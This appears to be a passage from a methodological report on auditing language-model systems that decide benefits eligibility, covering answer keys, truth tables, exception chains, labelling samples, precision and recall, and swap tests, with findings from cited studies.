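Legal training alone does not make coders agree. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained people to code the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act separately. Their code was on average 4.27% similar. The following week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms before coding, and the similarity rose to 57.64%. They coded different sections that week, so the meeting may not explain the whole rise. The first figure may also be low partly because the coders used different names for the same thing. Still, the result is a good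 reason to agree on the list of attributes before writing any formulas.

### The 32 combinations

Each of the heating grant's five criteria is either met or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. A table that lists them all with their results is called a truth table. This one is easier to count in two parts. The first bracket, C1 or C2, holds in three of its four combinations and fails only for someone who is under 65 and has no certificate. The second bracket, C3 or (C4 and not C5), has eight:

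| Income at most $1,800 (C3) | Medical costs above $300 (C4) | Savings above $10,000 (C5) | Combinations | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | No | Either | 2 | No |

Five of the eight combinations pass. Each of these five can occur with any of the three passing combinations of the first bracket, so 3 × 5 = 15 of the 32 overall combinations qualify and 17 do not. Maria is in the second row of the table.

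Running a faulty version of the rule through all 32 combinations shows how it fails:

| Version of the rule | Combinations that qualify | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | None |
| High savings cancel both routes | 9 | 6 false denials |
| Savings clause left out | 18 | 3 false approvals |
| Failed income test treated as final | 12 | 3 false denials |

These counts are not error rates, because some combinations are more common among applicants than others. Six wrong combinations could affect a few people or half the caseload, depending on how many people with low incomes also have high savings.

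A program with 20 criteria has more than a million combinations, so auditors usually have to choose among them. A common method in software testing is to include, for every criterion, two cases that differ only in that criterion and have different results. For the heating grant, Maria's case and five variations are enough. She becomes ineligible if she loses her certificate, has no medical costs, or has $12,000 saved. She still qualifies if she has no medical costs but earns $1,700, or if she has no certificate but is 66.

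Those six cases would still miss one fault in the table, the version in which high savings cancel both routes, because that version fails only when someone has both a low income and high savings. The auditor should run the full table when it is small enough.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Many benefit rules are exception chains, which are rules with an exception that a further condition can cancel or override. They have the form "A is required unless B, unless C cancels B, unless D overrides all".

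Suppose the heating grant also requires a recent fuel bill (A). Tenants whose rent includes heating are exempt (B), but the exemption does not cover people who rent from a close relative (C). During a declared cold emergency, nobody has to send a bill (D). An applicant satisfies this requirement if:

(B and not C) or D or A

A is sufficient by itself because anyone who sends the bill has met the requirement. "B and not C" means that the exemption in B counts only if C doesn't cancel it. C has no effect without B because there is no exemption to cancel. D is also sufficient by itself because the emergency lifts the requirement.

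Of the 16 combinations, 13 satisfy the requirement. In the three that fail, the applicant has neither a bill nor an emergency. In two of them the applicant never had the exemption, and in the third the applicant had it but rents from a relative.

"Overrides all" could also mean that the emergency only restores the exemption for people who rent from relatives. The formula would then be (B and (not C or D)) or A. The two versions differ for an applicant who has no bill during an emergency and whose rent doesn't include heating. The lawyer should settle that case before anyone uses the chain to test a model, especially since models can lose track of such chains.

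### What does not fit into a formula

People have been turning legislation into software for decades, an approach now known as "rules as code". The early projects treated interpretation as a minor problem. As Burdon and colleagues recount, a 1986 paper on coding the British Nationality Act reported "little difficulty" in resolving ambiguities. A team that coded Britain's supplementary benefit rules the next year wrote that accuracy was not critical to their experiment. Accuracy is critical in an audit, but some rules have no single accurate version.

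Terms that the rules leave open are the most familiar problem. TennCare, for example, would excuse a late appeal for "good cause". A key can cover what the law or the agency has settled, such as the deadline and any reasons the agency always accepts. For a reason nobody has ruled on, the correct result in the key is "send to a person", so a system that accepts or rejects the appeal by itself is wrong.

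Discretionary rules need similar treatment. If the agency may waive the savings limit for hardship, no formula can determine who should get a waiver. The key can instead require the system to refer every applicant who mentions hardship and would otherwise be denied because of savings.

When guidance conflicts, the key should accept either result for now, and the auditor should ask the agency to choose. Suppose Maria's medicines cost $290 a month and she spends $25 on bus fares to the clinic. The grant's manual counts travel as a medical cost, but a later circular to staff does not, so she qualifies only under the manual. Until the agency decides, the system still has to treat everyone alike, because if it counts Maria's fares but not her neighbor's, at least one decision is wrong whichever document prevails.

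The answer key should accept a range of answers when someone with authority could settle the dispute for all applicants at once, and a referral when the answer depends on weighing the facts of each case. The auditor should report how many test cases fall into each of these two groups, because a system can score 99% on the remaining cases even when most of the difficult decisions are in these groups.

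### The audit of Pennsylvania's screening tool

Escher and Banovic used an answer key like this before agencies had language models to test. Pennsylvania's website had a tool called "Do I Qualify?" that told people whether they were likely to get food assistance, child care subsidies and other benefits. The state refused to release the tool's code, so the researchers created 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census data, and had a script type each one into the website. A researcher trained in both law and computer science coded the rules from statutes and manuals, and the team compared the tool's answers with the results from the coded rules.

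The tool rejected every household for subsidized child care, although 3,198 (4.6%) qualified under the strictest version of the key. It also made false approvals, including one for free or reduced-price school meals for a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815.

The key also helped locate faults. The tool rejected one family for food assistance although the parents' combined income of $39,000 was under the $41,200 limit. Their 16-year-old son earned $5,000, which the rules exclude. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero, the tool accepted the family, so it had evidently been counting children's wages.

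The tool did not ask about some of the deductions that matter for food assistance, so the team wrote a strict version of the key and a generous one. 21,568 households (31.3%) qualified under the strict version and 26,945 (39.1%) under the generous one. The tool accepted 21,071 households, all of which qualified under both versions, so it wrongly rejected 497 even by the strict version. Another 5,377 households qualified only under the generous version, and the available facts could not settle whether they were eligible. With a single key, the team would have had to count all of those households as errors or none of them.

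### Using language models to write the code

Writing a key by hand is slow, and Pennsylvania's rules filled hundreds of pages. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, describes four experiments in which a Georgetown University team tested whether language models could do some of this work, using SNAP and Medicaid policies from seven states.

In the first experiment, ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o answered questions about eligibility without being given any policy documents. Their answers were mostly on topic but incomplete. Answers about who qualifies for a program overall scored 2.0 out of 5 for completeness, while answers about a single criterion scored 3.1.

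In the second, GPT-4o received passages from the official manuals. Accuracy was above 4 out of 5 for every program, but completeness ranged from 1.74 for SNAP in Georgia to 3.16 for SNAP in California. Low completeness is a serious weakness in an answer key, because an accurate summary can still omit the exemption that makes someone eligible. The two people who scored these answers were not experts in the states' policies, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

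In the third experiment, the team gave GPT-4o a handmade template for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, with blanks for items such as income limits and work requirements. From memory, the model got none of the income and asset limits right. With the policy documents, it filled in almost everything correctly. One exception was how long Georgia certifies a household before reviewing it. The relevant passage was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving the blank empty.

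In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide who must register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. With brief instructions, it produced a program that crashed and gave wrong results. With detailed instructions, the program was partly correct. The team expected better results from having the model write a summary, then an outline of the logic, then the code, but that program did not run. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who are medically unfit or care for a young child. The outline then exempted every caretaker, though the policy exempts only those looking after a child under six or an incapacitated person.

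The Georgetown team had no test cases written by policy experts. As Digital Government Hub acknowledges, they could not always tell whether the model had misread the policy or made a mistake in the code. An answer key would have helped with both problems. Their results come from 2024 models, and newer ones do much better.

### Coded rules against outside records

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, November 2026) tested human-written and machine-written code against answers produced independently of both. The main test concerned which South Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Listed companies state their status in their annual reports, which gave Bae 10,901 yearly answers from 1,677 companies. Two smaller tests used TAXSIM, an established US tax calculator, and German insurers' decisions about hospitals.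 Only some of these answers are official records, and the Korean ones are the companies' own assessments.

Bae's hand-written version of the Korean rules matched 89.1% of the companies' statements. In a sample of the mismatches, about a third pointed to ownership tests that the code omitted. Most mismatches seemed to come from missing facts rather than misread law.

The study also measured how much it matters to apply the law of the wrong year:

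| Test | Law applied | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 invented US tax returns | The previous year's | 50% changed by at least 1% |
| 1,800 of those returns | The latest year's (2022) | 91% changed by at least 1% |
| Korean company size decisions | The 2025 revenue limits | 3.5% |

The US figures are higher partly because the result is an amount of tax, which can change slightly for almost everyone when the brackets move. An eligibility decision changes only for people near the limit. If the heating grant raised its income limit to $1,850, using the old limit would affect only people with incomes between the two limits. The Korean figure is the better guide for that kind of change.

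Transitional rules had a larger effect in Korea. When the government replaced its size tests in 2015, one clause let companies that qualified under the old tests keep their status until March 2018. Adding that clause to the code raised agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86% to 89–90% for the years it covered. A programmer would look first in the main text of the law, but the clause is elsewhere. Code for a benefits program could make similar errors if it omitted a rule that let current recipients keep their grants for a winter after the agency tightened eligibility.

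Even a search by date can find the wrong document. The US tax authority publishes its inflation-adjusted amounts in the autumn for the following year. In all 11 tax years that Bae checked, the newest notice available on the filing deadline was for the wrong year.

The German test involved a rule that code could not fully capture. Hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations each year to keep offering them, but one that falls short can keep its permission unless insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast. Among hospital sites below the minimum with no formal exemption, 34% kept their permission for 2021 and 64% for 2022, when hospitals could cite the pandemic. The best simple threshold rule matched 89.8% of all decisions. Approving every site would have matched 91.7% but missed all 648 refusals. No formula could replace the insurers' judgment, so an answer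 key would need referrals for the cases that depend on it.

Four language models also wrote code for the study. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the exact provisions it needed, its Korean programs agreed with Bae's code on 98.9% of cases but with the companies on only 89.0%. Grading them only against Bae's reading would have made them look nearly perfect. For US taxes, Gemini's programs were within 1% of the calculator on essentially every return, even without the text of the law. Programs by the open model GPT-OSS 120B were that close on 47% of returns without the law and 57% with the right documents. An agency therefore can't rely on its model to supply the current limits.

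### When the key is wrong

The answer key is itself an interpretation of the law and may be mistaken. In the Universal Credit case, the High Court and the Court of Appeal read the same regulations differently, so a key based on the High Court's judgment would have needed correcting a year later.

The usual reply is that errors in an answer key are visible and need correcting only once. A caseworker can read the heating grant's formula and point out a wrong bracket. Once it is corrected, the auditor can rerun every test case in minutes.

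Bae's experience largely supports this reply. A check found that about 2% of the labels taken from the Korean reports were wrong, and correcting them only changed overall agreement from 89.2% to 89.1%. But the study had also used the reports to compare two readings of a disputed part of the transitional clause. The companies' statements favored Bae's reading by 113 to 104 before the correction and by 130 to 59 after it. An auditor who corrects a key therefore has to recheck every conclusion that depended on it, particularly those that depend on few cases.

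A mismatch can also mean that the system is right. On 52 US returns, programs written by a model followed the steps in the tax statute, while the calculator used an approximation. The differences were at most $52, but a marker that required exact matches would have counted the programs as wrong. The auditor should check the legal text whenever the system and the key disagree, at least until the cause is clear.

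The reply is weakest when the key and the system contain the same mistake, because then no mismatch appears. This could easily happen if the agency's policy office wrote the model's instructions and also approved the key. Bae found a milder form of the problem when comparing two ways of choosing which provisions to give Gemini. The better one led by 2.1 percentage points when measured against Bae's own code, but by only 0.6 points when measured against the companies' statements. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable, since a program that follows its author's reading more closely also copies the author's errors. An agency can reduce the risk by having an outside lawyer, such as one who represents applicants at hearings, decide some of the test cases independently.

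## Testing whether the model reads the right facts from the text

The answer key gives the right decision for any set of facts, but the model may take the wrong facts from the letter. To check this, the auditor needs a sample of real letters for which people have recorded every attribute by hand.

### Labelling a sample

The auditor draws letters at random from those the agency has received, including bad scans and attachments. Invented letters are useful later for testing for particular weaknesses, but they tend to be tidier than real ones. If 5% of applicants mention a disability certificate, only about ten of 200 random letters will mention one, so the auditor should draw extra letters from these applicants and report the results for that group separately.

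Two people who know the program then label every attribute in every letter, working separately and without seeing the model's output. They need written instructions, which for the heating grant would cover whose income counts, how to convert a yearly amount to a monthly one, which document prevails when two conflict, and when to write "unknown". Afterwards they compare labels, and a lawyer or an experienced caseworker decides any differences they can't resolve. If the two labelers often disagree about one attribute, the instructions are probably unclear, and rewriting them and labeling that attribute again is better than arguing over each case.

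The auditor calculates agreement between raters separately for each attribute, using the labels they gave before any discussion. A plain percentage can mislead when most of the answers are the same. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two raters with identical instructions read 199 research records and marked those that mentioned a relevant cohort, a group of people whom researchers follow over time. The published scores imply that one rater marked 30 records, the other marked 45, and both marked 26 of the same records. They agreed on 176 records, or 88%, mostly because both had left 150 unmarked. They agreed on only 53% of the 49 records that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, comes to about 0.63, where 1 is perfect. When raters agree this loosely, a model's score depends heavily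 on whose labels the auditor uses.

The number of letters depends on how precise the result has to be. For an expected accuracy *p* and a margin of error *m*, the usual formula at 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a check of facts that Google's Gemini models extracted from hospital discharge summaries. With an expected accuracy (*p*) of 80% and a margin (*m*) of 6 percentage points, the formula gave a sample of 171 cases for each section of the summary. Three doctors found the extractions between 92.2% and 99.8% accurate, depending on the section. They compared the output with the source side by side, which is quicker than labelling from scratch, but a reviewer who has already seen a plausible value may accept it too readily. For the heating grant, an expected accuracy of 98% and a margin of 2 points would require 189 letters.

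The clinical experts quoted in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) worried about how to validate a tool without existing labels. One described testing a model's instructions on five cases at a time. Small batches are fine for improving the instructions, but they provide little evidence of accuracy. A model that misreads one value in five would make no mistakes in about a third of five-case batches.

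### Scoring one attribute

Suppose the sample has 200 letters and the auditor is scoring monthly medical costs:

| Letter | Model | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an amount | Reports the correct amount | 69 |
| Gives an amount | Reports a wrong amount | 2 |
| Gives an amount | Leaves the field blank | 9 |
| Gives no amount | Reports an amount anyway | 4 |
| Gives no amount | Leaves the field blank | 116 |

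Precision is the share of the model's reported values that are correct. The model reported 75 amounts and 69 were right, so its precision is 92%. Recall is the share of the values in the letters that the model reported correctly. Eighty letters gave an amount, so its recall is 69 out of 80, or 86%. Two of the six wrong amounts came from letters that gave a different amount, so they lower both figures.

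Overall accuracy is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a model that always left the field blank would score 60%. Precision and recall also separate errors with different consequences. Low recall can cause false denials when the missed facts are medical costs and false approvals when they are savings.

Published accuracy figures need careful reading because studies define their measures differently. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 3.5 on questions that hospitals answer for a national registry of heart procedures. The models correctly identified why the patient had come to the catheterization lab for 3 of 25 patients. The paper reports a precision of 12% for this question but a recall of 100%, because only a refusal to answer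 counted against recall.

The same study's procedure is a good example to follow. Two certified abstractors, people trained to extract registry data from medical records, answered every question separately before seeing any output, then settled their differences. Before settling them, they agreed on about 98% of the answers. The language models matched the settled answers about 90% of the time overall, but 96% of the time on simple flags, such as whether a patient had received a certain drug, and 62% on the times of events. Easy questions came up in more records, which raised the overall score. The records came from only 25 patients, so the score for any single question is rough. The study also did not record human agreement by type of question, so the abstractors may have agreed less often on the hard ones. Carta Healthcare, which employs two of the authors, supplied the abstractors.

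Software can compare the model's values with the labels, but it has to compare amounts as numbers, not as text. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, tried scoring by text similarity and found that it scored wrong amounts too highly, since 10,000 and 100,000 differ by a single character. Under the heating grant, an error like that in an applicant's savings could change whether they are eligible.

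### How a model misreads a letter

Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, surveyed systems that match patients to clinical trials and grouped their errors by where they arise. Extraction errors occur when a model misses or misreads a fact, a measurement, a time span or a negation. Reasoning errors include deciding without information that the criterion requires. In the third group, the model's explanation doesn't match its answer. Ghosh and colleagues note that right answers with wrong explanations are hard to detect because evaluators seldom read the explanations of correct answers.

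The extraction errors translate easily to the heating grant, with a few additions:

| Error | Example | Test that provokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | The model overlooks Maria's medicines | Move the sentence to the end of a long letter |
| Another person's fact | It takes the daughter's $2,400 as Maria's income | Add a relative's income beside the applicant's |
| Wrong period or unit | It enters $4,080 a year for medicines as a monthly cost | Give the same cost per week, month and year |
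| Outdated value | It reports Maria's pay from before her hours changed | Give the old and new pay, in both orders |
| Negation | It reads "I no longer hold a certificate" as holding one | Write the sentence with and without "no longer" |
| Invented value | It enters $4,000 when Maria mentions savings but no amount | Delete the amount and keep the word "savings" |
| Silence read as "no" | It records no certificate because Maria never mentioned one | Delete the sentence about the certificate |

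In *Dementia-R1*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) counted several of these errors in real records. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, to extract patients' scores on three dementia scales from a Korean hospital's clinical notes so they could train another model to predict the disease. An expert audit of 200 notes for each scale found 589 of 600 values correct, or 98.2%.

Of the 11 errors, four were missed scores that lay outside the text the extraction covered. Another four were scores from the wrong scale. "GDS", for example, can stand for the Global Deterioration Scale, which the researchers wanted, or the Geriatric Depression Scale. In the last three, the note named the scale but gave no score, and the model invented one.

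An earlier round of the audit found some stranger errors. In one note, the model dated a November 2021 score to April 2022, the date of a laboratory test listed just below it. In another, the model reported a score of 30 out of 30 on a memory test. The entry after the test's heading was "8 / 30 secs", the result of a timed word exercise.

Kim and colleagues consider the errors random, but 11 are too few to rule out a pattern. The overall error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to a little over 3%. Their project could tolerate a much higher rate, since the finished model's predictions barely got worse when they deliberately corrupted the scores in 70% of a set of training samples. An eligibility system lacks that tolerance because each value is used in a decision about one person.

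### Provoking the errors

A random sample may contain only a few examples of each type of error, so the auditor also runs the tests in the table. Each test changes one thing in a letter whose labels the labellers have already settled, so the auditor knows the correct new value in advance. Moving sentences around should not change the model's output. If it does, the model is relying on where a fact appears.

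Amounts near a limit need their own set. Misreading Maria's income by $10 makes no difference at $1,950, but at $1,795 it can turn a pass into a fail. The set should reuse the amounts from the answer key's limit cases, written in digits and in words, along with vaguer phrases such as "just under $1,800". If the model's instructions mention the income limit, the auditor can run the letters repeatedly with and without it to see whether including it changes how the model reads the amounts.

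Auditors can use contradictory documents to test whether a model reports conflicts. Suppose Maria writes that she earns $1,950, but her payslip shows $1,750. Unless the rules give the payslip priority, the model should report both figures and flag the conflict for a caseworker. If it reports only one figure, it should at least report the same one when the auditor reverses the order of the documents. In the heart registry, a patient's arrival time could differ between the triage note, the ambulance handoff and the nursing intake, and the models gave the right time for only 5 of 25 patients.

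When a test changes a fact, as the one with "no longer" does, the auditor should give credit only if the model reads both versions correctly. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which contained a medical error in one version. The models saw each note separately and answered whether it contained an error. A model that always answers yes catches every error but gets no pair right, while random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. Thirteen of the 15 open models averaged below 25%, although many had moderate scores on the standard measures. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, tested on one of the four test sets, got 42% of pairs right.

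### When the letter leaves something out

If the form allows only "yes" and "no", a model that finds no mention of a disability certificate has to guess. Every attribute must therefore allow "unknown" as an answer, and the formula has to carry that answer through to the decision.

The logic is simple. An "or" is met if either part is met, even when the other is unknown. An "and" fails if either part fails, even when the other is unknown. "Not unknown" is still unknown, and so is any combination that the known parts don't settle. Here is what happens when Maria, who holds a certificate, leaves out her medical costs:

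| Income | Savings | Medical costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,950 | $4,000 | Unknown | Unknown, so ask her |
| $1,950 | $12,000 | Unknown | Not eligible |
| $1,700 | $4,000 | Unknown | Eligible |

Only in the first row does the missing fact matter. The agency can decide the other two cases without writing to her.

This method can be too cautious when a criterion appears more than once in a formula. The auditor can then try every combination of values for the missing facts, which takes four runs for two unknown yes-or-no criteria, and see whether the result changes.

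Models don't always use "unknown" correctly, even when the instructions offer it. In *Smart Trial*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether Reddit users discussing cancer met the criteria for clinical trials. The allowed answers were true, false and unknown. One user had written about a father's colon cancer. The model correctly noted in its reasoning that the post did not mention a diagnosis for the writer, but then answered "no" to whether the writer had recently received one. In another case, a model reasoned that a post had no information about a genetic variant and concluded, "So the answer is 'No.'"

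Similar mistakes occur when researchers use models to screen papers for a literature review. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) gives the example of a paper on estimating the effort software projects need. Its abstract didn't mention expert judgment, the subject of the review, so the model excluded it. The human screeners kept it to avoid losing a study that might be relevant.

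The opposite error is also common. In the colon cancer posts, Qwen2.5-72B answered "unknown" in 97% of the cases where that was right, but about half of its "unknown" answers were wrong, and it recognized only 9% of the criteria that users met. In a benefits office, a model like that would send most applicants a request for information they had already given. The auditor should therefore calculate precision and recall for "unknown" as well. A high score means little on a criterion for which "unknown" is nearly always right. The seven models averaged 89% on whether a user had recently taken antibiotics, which posts seldom mentioned, and 32% on whether the user had a recent diagnosis and a scheduled operation.

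Some rules specify what to conclude when the text omits a fact. If the heating grant's regulations required the agency to count undocumented medical costs as zero, then zero would be correct. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) allows for such rules by instructing models to preserve "any explicit default rule" and to answer "insufficient" only when information is still missing under that rule. One of the study's answer schemes also separates missing information from questions that do not apply. For example, the question of whether the landlord is a close relative does not apply to someone who owns her home.

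The caseworker also needs to see which criteria the model could not assess. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a hospital tool that suggests clinical trials to doctors and lists the criteria a patient meets separately from those it could not assess.

### Asking for a quotation

For every value it extracts, the model should also copy out the passage it relied on. Hamotskyi and colleagues built this into a system that checks whether Germany's central bank can accept a security, such as a bond, as collateral. The model reads the prospectus, the document that sets out the security's terms. It records each fact both as written and in a standard form, with an exact quotation, and must leave the field empty if the text doesn't support a value.

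Ordinary software can then search the letter for the quotation. If the words aren't there, the model has invented or altered them. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes a similar safeguard in a project that extracted facts from criminal court opinions. The model occasionally invented text, so the researchers added a step that matched its output to the original.

The model can quote a text accurately and still record the wrong value. If it enters $2,400 as Maria's income and quotes "she earns $2,400 a month", the software will find those words in the letter, but only someone who reads the previous sentence will see that "she" is the daughter. Similarly, the dementia score that the model assigned to the wrong visit did appear in the notes.

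To tell these failures apart, Zhang and Beheshti asked each model to cite its evidence and checked whether the citation overlapped with the one sentence that differed between the two notes. They focused on pairs where the model had wrongly reported an error in both versions. On the main English test set, the models had usually found the right sentence but misjudged it. They cited the sentence containing the actual error in about 70% of these pairs, compared with the 13% expected from picking a sentence at random, and missed the relevant sentence in both notes in only 18%.

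Those proportions won't hold for benefits letters, because copying an income is much easier than judging whether a treatment is a mistake, but the same method will work. For each wrong value, the auditor checks whether the model quoted the passage that the labellers used. If it did, the model needs clearer instructions about whose income counts or how to convert a yearly amount. If it quoted another passage or none, it failed to find the right one, and splitting long files into shorter parts may help.

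Correct results also need checking, because the model may have reached them from the wrong facts. One of the German bank's criteria is that the principal, the sum the borrower must repay, is a fixed amount. A model that picks out the wrong amount will still judge this criterion correctly if that amount is also fixed. Hamotskyi and colleagues therefore scored the extracted values separately from the criteria.

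### From medical records to benefits letters

Most of this evidence comes from medicine because hospitals have records that experts have already labelled or can label. The kinds of error should carry over to benefits letters, since a model can confuse two people or two dates in any text, but the error rates are much less likely to carry over. Clinicians write for other clinicians, using standard scales and headings. Maria doesn't know which facts the grant depends on, so she may leave one out or describe her daughter's finances at length. On the other hand, her letter is short, while a single question about a heart patient's history could draw on dozens of documents. A caseworker can also ask her what she meant.

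Several of the studies used small or older open models, and newer ones may well do better. Kim and colleagues also used notes machine-translated from Korean into English. These are reasons for an agency to test its own system on its own letters.

The German bank's task is closer to a benefits decision, because software applies written criteria to facts that a model has extracted. The better of the two models tested, Cohere's Command-R, had a precision of 91% and a recall of 82% for eligible securities. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored slightly lower on both. So even with the better model, the system wrongly rejected about 18% of eligible securities, although it could use human labels for the issuers' standard terms. Hamotskyi and colleagues describe this as a cautious setting that protects the bank, since staff can review the rejected documents. A benefits agency with the same recall would wrongly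 deny about 18% of its eligible applicants unless a person checked every rejection.

### When every fact has to be right

The bank's system rejected so many eligible securities because one misread criterion out of six was enough to sink the whole document. The same arithmetic applies to the heating grant. Suppose the model reads each of the five attributes correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one attribute makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. The chance that it reads all five correctly is:

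0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

About one letter in ten would contain at least one wrong fact. With 20 attributes, about one in three would. Not all of these mistakes change the decision, and the auditor can find the ones that do by replacing the model's values with the hand labels, a form of swap test.

Errors are rarely fully independent, because a blurred scan or a confusing sentence can cause errors in several facts at once. The share of entirely correct letters could range from 90%, if no two errors fell in the same letter, to 98%, if all the errors fell in the same 2% of letters and made all five facts wrong in each. The figure for independent errors is therefore close to the worst case for the number of letters affected. In the bank's system, multiplying Command-R's recall on the six criteria gives about 80%, a little below the 82% it achieved, so its errors seem to have been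 nearly independent.

Clustered errors affect fewer people, but often those people may be of the same kind, such as those who write by hand or in a second language. Clustering also makes a second reading less useful. If two models each misread income in 2% of letters and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 letter in 2,500. But if both models misread the same blurred scans, both could be wrong in nearly 2% of letters, and comparing their answers would not reveal the errors where they make the same mistake.

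If errors cluster within letters, 1,000 values taken from 200 letters, five from each, contain less information than 1,000 values from separate letters. The auditor should therefore calculate the margin of error from the number of letters.

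## Testing whether the model combines the criteria correctly

To test composition by itself, the auditor replaces Maria's letter with a list of facts: age 62, a disability certificate, income of $1,950 a month, medical costs of $340 a month, and savings of $4,000. The model gets this list with the same rules and instructions it has in the live system.

The list should give amounts, because the live system also has to compare them with the limits. If the model gets a case wrong, the auditor can rerun the case with the comparisons already made ("income: over the limit"). If the answer is now right, the model probably misapplied a limit. If it is still wrong, the model combined the results incorrectly.

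### Six cases for five criteria

Maria and the five variations from the answer key make each criterion decide the outcome once. Here the last applicant is exactly 65:

| Case | Change from Maria | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Eligible |
| 2 | No certificate | Not eligible |
| 3 | No medical costs | Not eligible |
| 4 | Savings of $12,000 | Not eligible |
| 5 | No medical costs, income of $1,700 | Eligible |
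| 6 | No certificate, aged 65 | Eligible |

Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the certificate, so if the model gives both the same answer, the certificate had no effect. Comparing case 1 with case 3 tests the effect of medical costs, and comparing case 1 with case 4 tests the effect of savings. Case 5 differs from case 3 only in income, and case 6 differs from case 2 only in age. Case 6 is exactly at the age limit, so if the model fails it, the auditor should repeat the test with an applicant aged 66.

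The method is economical for long rules. If each of 20 criteria appears once in the formula, 21 cases are enough.

In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) similarly reduced a larger test set. They wrote a checking program for each of 82 New York City benefits and generated 10,000 random households. They built the smaller set by repeatedly adding the household that triggered the most lines of code not yet reached. The resulting 56 households covered the same paths through the code as all 10,000.

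### What six cases miss

None of the six applicants meets both halves of an "or". A model that reads "65 or over or hold a certificate" as "one or the other, but not both" would deny a 70-year-old who has a certificate, yet still pass all six cases. A model would also pass if it made the same mistake with low income and high medical costs, or if it treated high savings as ruling out both financial routes.

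Three more cases would catch these faults: Maria aged 70, Maria with an income of $1,700, and case 5 with savings of $12,000. All three applicants qualify. But a language model may not follow a consistent formula and can fail on one combination for no obvious reason. The auditor should therefore run all 32 combinations at least once and use the smaller set for tests that need many repetitions.

Exception chains need their own test cases. The auditor can build up the fuel bill requirement one condition at a time, starting with the bill alone, then adding the tenants' exemption, its cancellation and the emergency override. Running the same applicants at every stage shows how deep the chain can get before the model starts to fail. The hardest case is an applicant who rents from her brother with heating included, has no bill and applies during an emergency, so all the later conditions apply at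 once. A minimal set of cases could leave her out, because an applicant who never had the exemption can also test whether the model applies the emergency override.

The auditor should also reword the rules without changing their meaning. They can move the income route after the medical one, change "unless savings exceed $10,000" to "applicants with savings above $10,000 cannot use this route", or turn a paragraph into a list. They can also add irrelevant details, such as the daughter's job, to the fact list. Once a lawyer has confirmed that a new version means the same as the original, the answer key still applies, and if the decision changes, the model got one of the versions wrong.

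New test cases also help, because a model may have seen published tests during training. *OpenExempt* (2026) describes a framework that generates legal reasoning tests on demand. It contrasts this with SARA, an established set of only a few hundred handmade tax cases.

### Finding the step that failed

On real letters, the model extracts the facts and combines them in one step, but a swap test can show which task caused a wrong decision. The auditor keeps the facts the model extracted and uses the answer key to combine them. If the decision is still wrong, the facts were bad enough to cause the error. If the decision is now right, the model had combined usable facts incorrectly.

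Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 invented letters and the model makes 70 wrong decisions. The swap might give these results:

| Model's decision | Model's facts | Answer key's decision on those facts | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one wrong | Wrong | 45 |
| Wrong | Good enough to decide correctly | Right | 25 |
| Right | At least one wrong | Right | 24 |
| Right | At least one wrong | Wrong | 6 |
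| Right | All right | Right | 900 |

Of the 70 errors, 45 are extraction errors and 25 are composition errors. Another 30 decisions are correct even though the model got a fact wrong. In 24 of them, the wrong fact doesn't affect the decision, as when the model mistook the daughter's income for Maria's. In the other six, two mistakes cancel out. For example, an applicant with Maria's income and medical costs but $12,000 in savings does not qualify. If the model reads the savings as $1,200 but also treats the failed income test as final, it still denies her.

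Based on the table, total errors would fall from 70 to 51 if the agency used a rule engine instead of the model to combine the criteria. The 25 composition errors would disappear, but the six cancelled mistakes would become wrong decisions.

Some of the 45 extraction errors may also hide composition errors. To find them, the auditor gives the model the hand-labeled facts for those letters in place of the facts it extracted. If the model still decides wrongly, more accurate extraction alone would not have corrected the decision.

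If a system goes straight from letter to decision without listing the facts, the auditor has to ask for them, and asking may change what the model does. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same contract questions with a plain instruction and with a more structured one. All five were less accurate with the structured instruction, by about 4 to 16 percentage points. The auditor should therefore compare the model's decisions with and without the request for facts. If many of them differ, the swap test results don't describe the system the agency is running. Asking for the facts in a separate call doesn't affect the original decision, but the model may list different facts from the ones it used to decide.

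### An experiment on exception chains

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report the most detailed test of whether models combine eligibility criteria correctly. All three work for Aethis, which develops a rule engine for such decisions. They gave language models the full text of a set of rules and a list of facts, with no special advice about exceptions, and asked whether the applicant qualified. They ran each case three times and took the majority answer.

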